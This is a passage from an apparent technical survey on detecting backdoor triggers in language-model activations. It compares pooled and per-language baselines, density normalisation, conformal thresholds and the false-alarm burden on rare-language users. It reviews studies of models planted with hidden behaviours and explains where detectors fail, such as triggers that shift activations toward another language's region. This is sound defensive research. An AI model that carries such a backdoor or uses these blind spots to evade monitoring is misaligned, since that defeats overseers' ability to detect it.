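Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, change the order of the steps. LOF picks the nearest neighbours first and then adjusts for density, whereas their method adjusts the distance to every reference and then takes the smallest. Let D(x, y) be the distance from x to reference y, and let h(y) be the average distance from y to its own K nearest references. The two versions of the score are

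ratio: min over y of D(x, y)/h(y)

difference: min over y of [D(x, y) − h(y)]

For inputs between strata, it matters whether a score chooses the nearest reference before or after dividing by the local spacing. Suppose neighbouring references are 1 apart in English and 3 apart in Swahili. A harmless Swahili prompt containing some English lies 2.9 from an English reference and 3 from a Swahili one. With K = 1, LOF uses the English reference because it is closer, and gives 2.9/1 = 2.9. The ratio score is the smaller of 2.9/1 and 3/3, which is 1, so the prompt looks normal.

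The table uses the same spacings and a trigger that adds 2 to the distance from the nearest reference.

| Input | Plain distance | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless English | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triggered English | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless Swahili | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Triggered Swahili | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |

With uncorrected distances, a triggered English prompt and a harmless Swahili one get the same score. The ratio and the difference both separate them, but the ratio makes the trigger harder to detect in Swahili than in English. The difference avoids this problem as long as the trigger moves activations equally far in both languages, but it will still produce more false alarms in the sparser language if harmless scores vary more there.

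Both versions correct for sparsity in a region, whether the language is rare or its activations are loosely clustered, and neither requires identifying the cause. Wilkinghoff and Tan show that a closely related correction cancels n and ρ from their formula. A mismatch remains if activations vary in more directions in some strata than in others.

If the score is the minimum over all references, a single isolated reference can make a large region look normal. Suppose one reference is 10 away from its nearest neighbour. A triggered English prompt that is 5 from the nearest English reference and 11 from the isolated one gets a ratio of 1.1 instead of 5. The auditor could limit this by capping h(y) at the spacing of the sparsest stratum they want to protect.

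PatchCore raises the anomaly score when the nearest reference is itself isolated. That makes sense if rare patterns in images of a single product are suspicious, but with a corpus that contains little Swahili, it would produce even more false alarms on harmless Swahili text.

### Evidence from machine sounds

The closest controlled test of these corrections comes from detecting machine faults by sound. For each machine, the reference set has 990 normal recordings from a common domain and 10 from a rare one. The domains might differ in machine settings or background noise. The test set has equal numbers of recordings from both domains, and the detector has to score them without domain labels.

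Wilkinghoff and colleagues compared several methods on four years of data from an annual competition. They used five systems to turn recordings into vectors: one trained on the machine sounds, an ensemble of ten such models, and three general-purpose audio models used without further training. Their performance measure combines ordinary AUROC with AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%. A score of 50% is chance. The table shows averages over the five systems.

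| Method | Rare domain | Common domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, uncorrected | 52.8% | 65.0% | 58.2% |
| Common domain reduced to 16 averages | 55.6% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| SMOTE oversampling | 56.0% | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 58.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Standardised scores for each domain | 58.9% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Density normalisation, ratio | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
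| Density normalisation, difference | 60.5% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

Without a correction, detection in the rare domain was barely better than chance. The difference version gained 7.7 points there and lost 2.6 in the common domain. Every method involved a similar trade-off. Oversampling lowered detection least in the common domain but improved it little in the rare one. LOF improved detection a lot in the rare domain but lowered it most in the common one.

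The overall figures weight the two domains equally. If 99% of an auditor's prompts are in common languages, losing 2.6 points on those prompts could matter more than gaining 7.7 on the rest, unless the rare languages cause most of the false alarms.

Standardisation subtracts the average score in each domain and divides by the standard deviation. It performed almost as well as density normalisation, but it had an unfair advantage, because the averages and standard deviations came from the test recordings, including the faulty ones. When Wilkinghoff and colleagues calculated them from the training recordings instead, performance was worse than with no correction. They don't explain why, but ten recordings are very few for estimating these values. Even with Gaussian scores, a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter.

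The three general-purpose models most closely match an auditor's situation, since an auditor can't retrain the model to produce more convenient activations. Reducing the common domain to 16 averages made all three worse overall, while the difference version improved them by 2.4 to 3.5 points.

### Neighbourhoods that cross into another group

Wilkinghoff and colleagues found that averaging h(y) over more neighbours often made detection worse, even though it should make h(y) less noisy, and they recommended K = 1. *Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to neighbourhoods that extend beyond the reference's own cluster. This happens at a smaller K in the rare domain, which has few recordings.

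Suppose a Swahili reference's five nearest neighbours are at distances of 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 9.0 and 9.1, and the last two are English. With K = 3, h(y) is about 3.1, and a triggered prompt at a distance of 5 gets a ratio of 1.6. With K = 5, h(y) is 5.5 and the ratio drops to 0.9, so the triggered prompt looks more normal than a typical harmless one.

The proposed remedy finds the jump by dividing each neighbour's distance by the next one's, which gives 0.97, 0.94, 0.37 and 0.99 in this example. It stops expanding the neighbourhood near a sharp drop in this ratio. The full method also smooths the ratios and uses two neighbours in very sparse regions.

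Adaptive neighbourhoods made the choice of K much less important but improved detection only slightly. Across five models and five datasets, average performance was 62.9% without normalisation, 65.9% with K = 2 and 66.1% with adaptive neighbourhoods.

A simpler change helped more. It multiplies the density correction by a strength α, which turns the ratio score into

min over y of [log D(x, y) − α log h(y)]

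Setting α = 0 gives the plain distance, and α = 1 gives the full ratio correction. With K = 2, choosing the α that minimised the variance of the reference scores raised the average from 65.9% to 66.9%. An auditor could choose α the same way, since the method requires neither labels nor triggered prompts.

### From machine sounds to language models

The imbalance of 990 to 10 is close to that of a language with a 1% share of a reference set, and density normalisation works on any set of vectors. The improvement may not be the same size for activations. A machine fault is a different kind of anomaly from a trigger, and even the best overall result was only about 12 points above chance on the combined measure.

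The experiments also used a separate reference set for each machine, so the detector never searched a mixture of fans, pumps and toy cars. The results therefore support correcting for density within a group more than replacing dozens of language and format groups with a single search.

Like the smallest-distance rule, an unrestricted search fails to flag an English prompt if a trigger moves its activation into the region occupied by French prompts. Density normalisation can make this worse by reducing the distances to references in sparse strata. Wilkinghoff and Tan tested recordings from another domain as stand-ins for anomalies when choosing between detectors, and found these recordings generally less useful once the scores were density-normalised. Searching only references in the prompt's language, as identified from its text, avoids the problem but requires language labels again.

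A nearest-neighbour search also benefits from whitening, and dividing each vector by its length is no substitute. But whitening requires a covariance estimate, so the search doesn't fully avoid the sample-size problem. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) combines the two for images by estimating a covariance and then searching a limited store of reference vectors. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses neighbourhood statistics to compare prompts with a corpus of benign ones, but it looks for harmful or off-topic prompts, not hidden triggers.

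Storage is manageable if the auditor keeps one activation per prompt. At two bytes per number, 10,000 activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up 82 megabytes, and a million take up 8.2 gigabytes. Storing all 32 layers for a million prompts would take about 260 gigabytes, and storing activations for every token could take hundreds of times more. A full covariance matrix for one layer takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, however many prompts are used to compute it.

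Searching takes less compute than running the model. Comparing one activation with a million others takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly half of what the model needs to process a single token. Sun and colleagues' search through the full ImageNet training set added about 3 milliseconds per image. Coreset selection is slower, and *LUMIN* (2026) points out that the number of distances it needs can grow with the square of the corpus size. However, the auditor only has to do it once for each version of the corpus.

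A stored corpus is also easy to correct. When a reviewer finds that an alarm came from a harmless Swahili prompt, the auditor can add its activation to the store without refitting a covariance. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested corrections to the stored references of an image detector, and found that they tended to help in categories the store covered thinly. If the same holds for activations, reviewers' time would be best spent on rare languages. However, adding a triggered prompt by mistake would make similar prompts look normal.

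## Is it enough to give each language or domain its own alarm threshold?

A separate threshold is the simplest kind of separate baseline. The auditor keeps one pooled mean and covariance, computes the same D² for every input, and raises an alarm in stratum s only when D² exceeds that stratum's threshold tₛ. With enough harmless Swahili prompts, the auditor can lower the false-positive rate in Swahili to any chosen level, but this doesn't always make triggers in Swahili detectable.

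### What a threshold leaves unchanged

A threshold only sets how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Changing it doesn't reorder the inputs within a stratum, so the AUROC for that stratum stays the same. Standardising the scores in each domain, as in the machine-sound experiments, has the same limitation. Using a new mean or covariance of the activations can change the order.

In the two-language example, the means are 10 apart on one axis and the rarer language has a 1% share. An input at the centre of the rarer language has a pooled score of 49, and a threshold of 75 for that language alone would flag 1% of its harmless inputs. If a trigger shifts activations 4 units away from the common language, the detector catches 95% of the triggered inputs. If the shift is towards the common language, the score at the centre drops to about 17 and the detector catches practically none. Lowering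 the threshold to 17 would catch half of them, but it would also flag practically every harmless input in the rarer language. Measuring from that language's own mean catches 92% of triggered inputs for a shift in either direction.

A separate threshold for each language works much better against triggers that act in directions unrelated to the gap between the two languages. With 4,096 dimensions, the gap adds about 49 points to a typical score in the rarer language, and a higher threshold for that language offsets the increase. The gap also raises the standard deviation of the scores from 90.5 to 91, which hardly changes sensitivity. Separate means would therefore add little against these triggers.

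A separate threshold can also correct for a difference in covariance if only the overall scale differs. Suppose the detector already measures from each stratum's own mean, and one stratum has 5% more variance in every direction. Multiplying its threshold by 1.05 corrects for this. The threshold can't correct for a difference in shape, such as when half of the stratum's variances are 1.6 times the shared values and the other half are smaller by the same factor. In that case, a trigger along one of the lower-variance directions would raise the score nearly twice as much, in standard deviations of the harmless scores, if the detector used the stratum's own covariance instead of the shared one.

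### Setting a threshold on held-out inputs

Conformal calibration turns any anomaly score into an alarm rule with a guaranteed false-positive rate. The auditor scores n harmless inputs that played no part in fitting the mean and covariance, then computes for each new input x

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above D²(x)) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the target rate. This is the same as putting the threshold at the k-th largest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

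The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and a new harmless input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the inputs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top k is k/(n + 1), which is at most α. The activations need not be Gaussian. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. Even a detector that gave random scores would meet it, so meeting the guarantee is not evidence that a detector catches anomalies.

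The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set. They use an earlier result that, for continuous scores, the actual false-positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The table applies this result to thresholds an auditor might use.

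| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Rate exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | 1% | 3.0% |
| 299 | Largest score | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 999 | Tenth-largest score | 1% | 1.6% |
| 999 | Fifth-largest score | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 9,999 | Hundredth-largest score | 1% | 1.2% |

With 99 inputs, the expected false-alarm rate is 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 3%. With 999 inputs and the tenth-largest score as the threshold, the standard deviation of the true rate is about 0.3 percentage points. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, an auditor needs at least 299 inputs and a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for finding this threshold. With 999 inputs, the threshold would be the fifth-largest score, which on average produces only half the permitted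 false alarms.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. A threshold tuned on ordinary validation data gave 4.0% on new emails, while conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails gave 0.8%. The share of malicious emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, because calibration made the threshold stricter without changing how the emails were ranked. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. That model gave only ten distinct scores, so no threshold gave a false-positive rate close to 1%. D² takes continuous values, so it avoids this problem.

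### One calibration set per stratum

An overall error rate can hide large differences between categories. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) therefore computes p(x) using only calibration inputs from the same category as x, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Vovk proved that, given exchangeability, this keeps the error rate within each category at or below the target.

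*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) states the guarantee under a weaker condition, exchangeability within each group. This matters to an auditor because the mix of languages changes over time. If Swahili grows from 1% to 5% of traffic while the Swahili prompts themselves stay the same, the Swahili threshold remains valid.

The guarantee in *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers any fixed grouping, including one discovered without labels. An auditor could therefore use clusters instead of named groups such as languages, provided that the calibration scores did not influence the cluster boundaries. There is still a danger that a cluster will consist of triggered inputs.

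In a stratum with n calibration inputs, the lowest false-positive rate above zero that the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% requires 99 inputs and a target of 0.1% requires 999. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) proved in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that using the same data more cleverly can't lower this minimum. For targets below it, a deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration inputs and is valid for every exchangeable distribution must use its most cautious setting, which for an alarm means never going off. A small stratum can still borrow data from other strata, but it then loses the unconditional guarantee. If the share of harmless inputs above the threshold differs by 2 points between Swahili and the languages it borrows from, an alarm with a target of 1% could have an actual false-positive rate of 3% in Swahili.

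When strata overlap, as Python and Swahili can, the auditor doesn't need 99 inputs for every combination. One method that Aldirawi and Guo study calibrates each original group separately. Applied to alarms, it flags a Python file with Swahili comments only if the score exceeds both the Swahili and Python thresholds. Each group's false-positive rate then stays within its target, and the auditor needs only 40 thresholds for thirty languages and ten formats. However, the method is less sensitive, since the actual false-positive rates can fall well below their targets. Calibrating the combined rule directly sometimes restores the lost sensitivity, but neither approach was always better in Aldirawi and Guo's experiments.

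Instead of using separate groups, *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) gives more weight to calibration inputs whose context resembles that of the new input. For bike rentals, which peak around 8:00 and 18:00, it compares a morning count mostly with other morning counts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, warn that such weighting reduces the effective sample size and can do worse than one pooled calibration when calibration data is scarce. They improve the estimates by adding the new, unlabelled inputs and correcting for the anomalies among them. But their guarantee for a single input's p-value holds on average over contexts, so Swahili inputs could still raise too many false alarms.

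### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability is hard to secure, even within one language. An auditor who calibrates on Swahili encyclopedia articles and then screens Swahili chat messages is still comparing texts from different distributions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured how a change in request templates and source formats affects guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The thresholds flagged none of 192 calibration replies from each of two models. With new but still legitimate templates and formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

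Bista and colleagues bound the false-positive rate in such cases. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is ε, the rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so a shift of only 0.05 could raise the rate from a target of 1% to 6%. They also point out that confirmed-harmless examples are not a random sample. An earlier version of the system cleared some of them automatically, and these probably had low scores, so a threshold set on confirmed-harmless examples would be too low.

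### An early test of cluster thresholds

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, compared separate thresholds with a single one on image models. They had good reason to expect separate thresholds to work better, because the clusters differed in spread. In one model, the distance from the centre that took in 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the loosest cluster as for the tightest. They then converted each distance into its position among the distances in that cluster, which has the same effect as giving each cluster its own threshold.

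In most cases a single threshold had a slightly higher AUROC than separate ones. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that the clusters overlapped enough for one threshold to be enough. Separate thresholds may also have done worse because they make the detector more lenient around loose clusters, where anomalies may often fall.

The result is a reason not to expect better overall detection from separate thresholds. Like other tests on equal-sized image classes, it provides little evidence about false alarms in rare languages. Comparing the clusters' false-positive rates at a fixed overall rate would have shown whether some clusters get more false alarms than others, which is what an auditor wants to know.

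### How should the alarms be shared out?

So far every stratum has had the same target, but the calibration doesn't require this. A single threshold on the pooled score also divides the alarms among strata, giving most of them to whichever strata happen to score high.

*Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) shows how much results can depend on whether groups are analysed together or separately. A study compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis, designed so that about a tenth of the reported differences would be false, found differences at 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves found 281 in the front and none in the back, so the combined threshold had been too strict for the front and too lenient for the back.

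Suppose the auditor wants to catch as many triggered inputs as possible for a fixed number of false alarms. Let qₛ be stratum s's share of harmless traffic, πₛ its share of triggered inputs, fₛ its false-positive rate and gₛ(fₛ) the sensitivity at that rate. The task is to maximise π₁g₁(f₁) + π₂g₂(f₂) + … while keeping q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … within the budget. When the sensitivity curves are smooth and flatten out as fₛ rises, the best split makes

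(πₛ/qₛ) · gₛ′(fₛ)

equal in all strata, where gₛ′ is the extra sensitivity gained per extra unit of false-positive rate. If one stratum had a higher value than another, moving some false alarms to it would catch more triggers. Equal false-positive rates are therefore optimal if triggers are spread in proportion to traffic and the detector works equally well everywhere, but generally not otherwise.

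Cai and Sun reach the same kind of rule for scientific data in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*. They use each case's score and group to calculate the probability that it is a real effect, then apply one cutoff to that probability in all groups. They consider imposing the same error level on every group somewhat arbitrary, and in their simulations both the pooled and the separate analysis missed more real effects than the single cutoff did. Their method estimates from the data how common real effects are in each group, which is feasible when they make up 10% or 20% of cases, but an auditor looking for ten triggered prompts in a million has to guess how common they are in each group.

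The guess matters less when a stratum is tiny, because a stratum with 0.1% of traffic can have a 20% false-positive rate and add only 0.02 percentage points to the total false-positive rate. The table assumes Gaussian scores, a trigger that raises them by two standard deviations in every stratum, and a total false-positive rate of 1%.

| Rate in the rare stratum | Rate elsewhere | Triggers caught if 0.1% are in the rare stratum | Triggers caught if 10% are in the rare stratum |
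|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 0.98% | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 0.95% | 36.6% | 42.6% |

Setting the rare stratum's false-alarm rate to 20% raises overall detection by almost 5 points if the auditor is right to suspect that stratum, and lowers it by 0.2 points if not. When the suspicion is right, sensitivity within the stratum rises from 37% to 88%, and raising the rate further to 50% adds little. The 20% rate also uses reviewers' time well in that case. With ten triggers in a million prompts and one of them in the rare stratum, reviewers would read about 230 false alarms there for each trigger caught, compared with about 2,950 elsewhere.

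An auditor who doesn't know which stratum contains the trigger could prepare for the worst case, in which an attacker knows the thresholds and picks the stratum with the lowest sensitivity. The best defence is then to equalise sensitivity, which can require very different false-positive rates. Suppose a trigger raises scores by two standard deviations in English but only one in Swahili. A 1% false-positive rate in English catches 37% of triggered inputs, and catching the same share in Swahili requires a rate of about 9%. The auditor needs examples of triggered inputs in both languages to find that rate. Setting equal false-positive rates requires only harmless inputs, which is a strong practical argument for doing so.

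### Who bears the false alarms?

The total false-positive rate counts every false alarm equally, wherever it occurs. For someone who writes only in the rare language, the 0.02 points mean a one in five chance of a false alarm on each harmless prompt. If false alarms were independent, ten harmless prompts would set off at least one alarm 89% of the time, compared with 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

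A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested as high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, showed that the rule with the greatest benefit for a given cost of detention applies one risk threshold to everyone. Equalising false-positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race, and in their data this could noticeably reduce public safety.

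Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false-positive rates are not a measure of fairness. When a score for predicting rearrest means the same probability for both groups, a single threshold treats equal risks equally but produces more false positives in the group with more rearrests. In Long's view, a fair procedure uses a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of the people exposed to its mistakes.

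This is a good argument against treating equal rates as a goal in itself, but it doesn't justify a single threshold on the pooled D². Long's argument requires calibrated scores, but a D² of 4,400 may be suspicious in English and ordinary in Swahili. He gives a similar example of a bad score, using weight to predict height. A woman who weighs 120 pounds is probably taller than a man of the same weight, so a single weight cutoff would treat men and women of the same height differently. A pooled detector gives rare-language users more false alarms because it has seen little of their language, so those alarms aren't evidence that they use triggers more often.

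The people harmed by false alarms may also not be the ones who benefit from detection. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) makes this point about content filters, where a false positive mainly hurts the publisher and a miss hurts the reader. It recommends using the same probability threshold for two groups if each kind of error is as harmful in one group as in the other. For a trigger detector, the harm may well differ between groups. A blocked prompt is worse for someone who has no other language to switch to, and a flagged Swahili prompt may wait longer for a reviewer who can read it.

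An alarm's consequences therefore matter as much as its frequency. If an alarm only starts a second automated check, a 20% rate in a small stratum has almost no effect on its users and seems justified even on a weak suspicion. If an alarm blocks the prompt or sends a private conversation to a human reader, equal rates across strata are the better default, and the auditor should have specific evidence about a language before subjecting its speakers to more alarms than everyone else.

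## What have tests on language models shown so far?

No published study seems to have fitted both pooled and separate baselines to the same language model and compared how well each detects a known trigger. The machine-sound experiments are still the closest controlled comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues tested language models with planted triggers, but they judged every group of ten prompts against one pooled distribution of 518 groups, whatever the topic.

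The evidence from language models is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from detectors that used a single kind of baseline and were tested on inputs that differed harmlessly from the reference set.

### Two partial comparisons

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) comes closest to testing a global baseline against separate ones, though it detects unsafe prompts rather than triggers. It divides its data into clusters and fits a function to each, with a penalty that pulls these functions towards a global one. A cluster's function can differ from the global function if the cluster has many labelled examples, but matches it exactly if the cluster has none. The penalty shares data across clusters in much the same way as the hierarchical prior on covariances.

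The paper's evaluation is close to what an auditor needs. It uses a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe prompts, and measures how many harmless inputs the detector flags at that threshold in two unfamiliar collections of 10,042 and 43,835 examples. But an auditor has no labelled examples of an unknown trigger, and a detector that recognises dangerous requests may miss a hidden behaviour.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) tested detectors on models with planted triggers. One detector scores each prompt by how far the fine-tuned model's activation is from the original model's, measured at a middle layer just before the reply begins. The threshold was the 98th percentile of scores on 5,000 WildChat prompts, so about 2% of ordinary prompts would raise an alarm.

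Harmful requests without the trigger raised false alarms much more often. Some of the models had learned the hidden behaviour during safety training, which also changes how a model processes harmful requests, so the score reflected both changes.

A separate threshold for harmful requests would bring their false-positive rate down to 2%. But in some cases harmful requests without the trigger scored higher than those with it, so no threshold could separate them correctly. A separate mean might do better, because the score uses only the size of the change, not its direction. *Watch the Weights* didn't test this, and concluded that the detector was impractical.

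### Models that follow a faulty rule for Bob

Johnston and colleagues have run the most thorough tests of activation detectors on language models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Each of these "quirky" models answers correctly when the prompt names Alice but follows a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition, the rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high.

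The reference set (called the "trusted set") contained only Alice prompts, with four names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test prompts came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A normal test prompt therefore differed from the reference set in name, difficulty and question, although the model was processing it in the normal way.

In an earlier update on this work, EleutherAI reported that using many names instead of two hurt even a detector that used probes (simple classifiers) trained to predict the model's answer from its activations. A good probe of this kind should ignore who is asking, but a feature irrelevant to the answer can evidently still affect such detectors.

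Each model learned one task, and its reference set came from the same task. These experiments therefore measure how well a detector works when the domain already has its own baseline. The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, for seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
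| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models, but on the other tasks Llama's scores were close to chance. The scores on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks are uninformative because Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Bob differently on them. It had learned to do so on the populations and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still failed there, so a baseline from the right domain is not enough to make a hidden behaviour detectable.

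The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the plain Mahalanobis detector. LOF, which corrects for local density, scored slightly higher than Mahalanobis, at 0.846 and 0.762. In EleutherAI's earlier results for Mistral, however, Mahalanobis scored higher, at 0.871 to LOF's 0.846. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Each reference set covered a single task, so a local method had little unevenness in density to correct.

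Johnston and colleagues also mention that a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance did poorly in preliminary tests. This fits the geometric argument that subtracting the pooled score can cancel the evidence of a trigger.

### A harmless shift that AUROC doesn't penalise

In two of the tasks, the answers were accidentally linked to difficulty. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", and the population questions had the same problem. This flaw makes the two tasks more useful here, because the normal test prompts came with answers that hardly ever appeared in the detector's reference set.

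On Mistral, detectors worked on the population task despite the harmless shift from easy to hard questions, but they were close to chance on the science questions. EleutherAI's plots suggest why they worked on the population task. At layer 16, Alice and Bob prompts separated along the axis of greatest variance, while easy and hard questions separated along the second axis, so the hidden behaviour and the harmless shift moved activations in different directions.

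AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms the harmless shift from easy to hard questions would cause. It compares hard Alice prompts with hard Bob prompts, and both are far from the easy questions in the reference set. If the auditor set a threshold on easy questions, the detector could flag every hard question, normal or not, and still have an AUROC of 1 as long as every Bob prompt scored higher than every Alice prompt. The results of Johnston and colleagues support the idea that a trigger can remain distinguishable within an unfamiliar stratum, but their paper doesn't report false-positive rates at a threshold set on the trusted prompts.

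### Why the best score might pick out Swahili

The figures of 0.936 and 0.791 come from a detector called quantum entropy, which needs a batch of unlabelled test prompts as well as the reference set. It whitens the test activations with the reference covariance, then finds the axis along which they vary most. Its score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that axis.

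This works well if the hidden behaviour causes most of the extra variance. If a group makes up a fraction q of the test prompts and lies r standard deviations from the rest, it adds q(1 − q)r² to the variance along the line between them. If Bob's prompts were half of the test set and r were 10, they would add 25.

If an auditor were looking for ten triggered prompts in a million, those prompts would add only 0.001 with the same r, while a language missing from the reference set would add about 1 if it made up 1% of the traffic. The detector would probably select the axis for that language and give harmless prompts in that language even higher scores.

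Separate baselines could help here. If the auditor first subtracted each language's mean activation from the activations of its prompts, in both the reference set and the test batch, differences between languages would no longer dominate the extra variance. A trigger in ten prompts out of a million would still be too rare to find this way, but one in a large share of the Swahili prompts might stand out.

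### Distance between the centres

Detection performance closely tracked a ratio that EleutherAI calculated for each task and layer, the squared distance between the Alice and Bob centres divided by the total variance of the test prompts:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception, possibly because of the shift in their answers. Llama had lower values of S than Mistral, which may explain its worse results.

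Pooling strata can lower S because total variance includes the variance between them. Suppose S is 0.1 for prompts in one language. If adding other languages and formats triples the total variance while the trigger's effect stays the same, S falls to 0.033, which is in the range where detection was unreliable.

But that calculation probably exaggerates the damage, because S weights variance equally in every direction. In a Mahalanobis detector, differences between strata weaken the evidence only along the axes where their means differ. EleutherAI's result shows that a trigger's effect must be large relative to normal variation, but the covariance formulas are a better guide to which variation matters.

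An auditor can't calculate S without triggered prompts. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs only ordinary prompts, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's output scores, explained only about a fifth of the differences in S. After the Llama results, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop an important hidden behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

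### One baseline for fourteen languages

The strongest case for a single baseline comes from *Trust The Typical*, which flags harmful prompts by comparing them with safe ones. If one English reference set were enough for every language, an auditor would not need to label languages, rely on small samples or match inputs to groups.

The detector passes each prompt through three text encoders. For each encoder, it calculates four measures of how the prompt's vector relates to nearby vectors, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any reference prompt. It fits a model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and gives a high score to prompts whose numbers are unusual under that model.

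The paper describes a single detector trained only on safe English text. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in 14 languages, one version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, scored slightly higher in several languages but only 0.825 in Russian. The detector also did well in specialised domains. At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts about code, it flagged less than 1% of safe prompts.

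These figures are impressive, but they don't show that the detector accepts harmless text in languages other than English. In the multilingual test, the harmful prompts came from two benchmarks sorted by language, while the 30,000 safe prompts came from OpenAssistant conversations. The paper lists no set of harmless prompts for each language and reports no false-positive rate by language. A detector that flagged everything not in English would have had an AUROC near 1 in every other language.

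*Trust The Typical* must be doing more than that, since it also reached 0.98 on English. But the safe and harmful English prompts came from different collections, so differences in style or length could have helped. The reference set also may not have been purely English, because OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in many languages and the appendix doesn't mention removing other languages from the safe prompts.

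The domain results have a similar gap. The figure of less than 1% for code is the share of general safe prompts that the detector flagged, so it doesn't show how often the detector flags harmless code.

One of the paper's tests used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Language models often refuse these safe prompts by mistake. At the threshold that caught 95% of the toxic prompts, the detector flagged between 22% and 25% of the safe ones. The detector had been trained on 3,500 safe OR-Bench prompts, so the paper's best evidence about false alarms in a difficult domain comes from a detector with a separate baseline for that domain.

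Two of the four neighbourhood measures also depend on the other prompts in the test batch. They are based on whether any reference prompts fall inside a circle around each new prompt that extends to its nearest neighbours in the batch. When a batch contains many similar toxic prompts, their circles are small and contain no reference prompts. A large batch of harmless Swahili prompts could have the same effect. If a batch contains only one triggered prompt, its nearest neighbours are ordinary prompts, so its circle could well contain reference prompts.

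Without these two measures, detection was much worse. On the multilingual benchmark XSafety, the share of safe prompts flagged at the 95% threshold rose from about 1% to 35%. The version without them is closer to what an auditor could use to screen prompts one at a time.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) translates safe and unsafe prompts and compares thresholds chosen for each language with one threshold set on English, a comparison that *Trust The Typical* lacks. With one encoder and separate thresholds that kept the false-positive rate at 1% or below, the detector caught between 78.5% and 91.9% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, depending on the language. It missed most of the unsafe prompts in a more varied benchmark. However, this detector looks for similarity to known English attacks, so unfamiliar languages may cause missed attacks more than false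 alarms.

All these detectors take their input from text encoders rather than the model being audited, so they can't detect that a phrase has triggered a hidden behaviour in that model.

### An accidental comparison of one mean with eight

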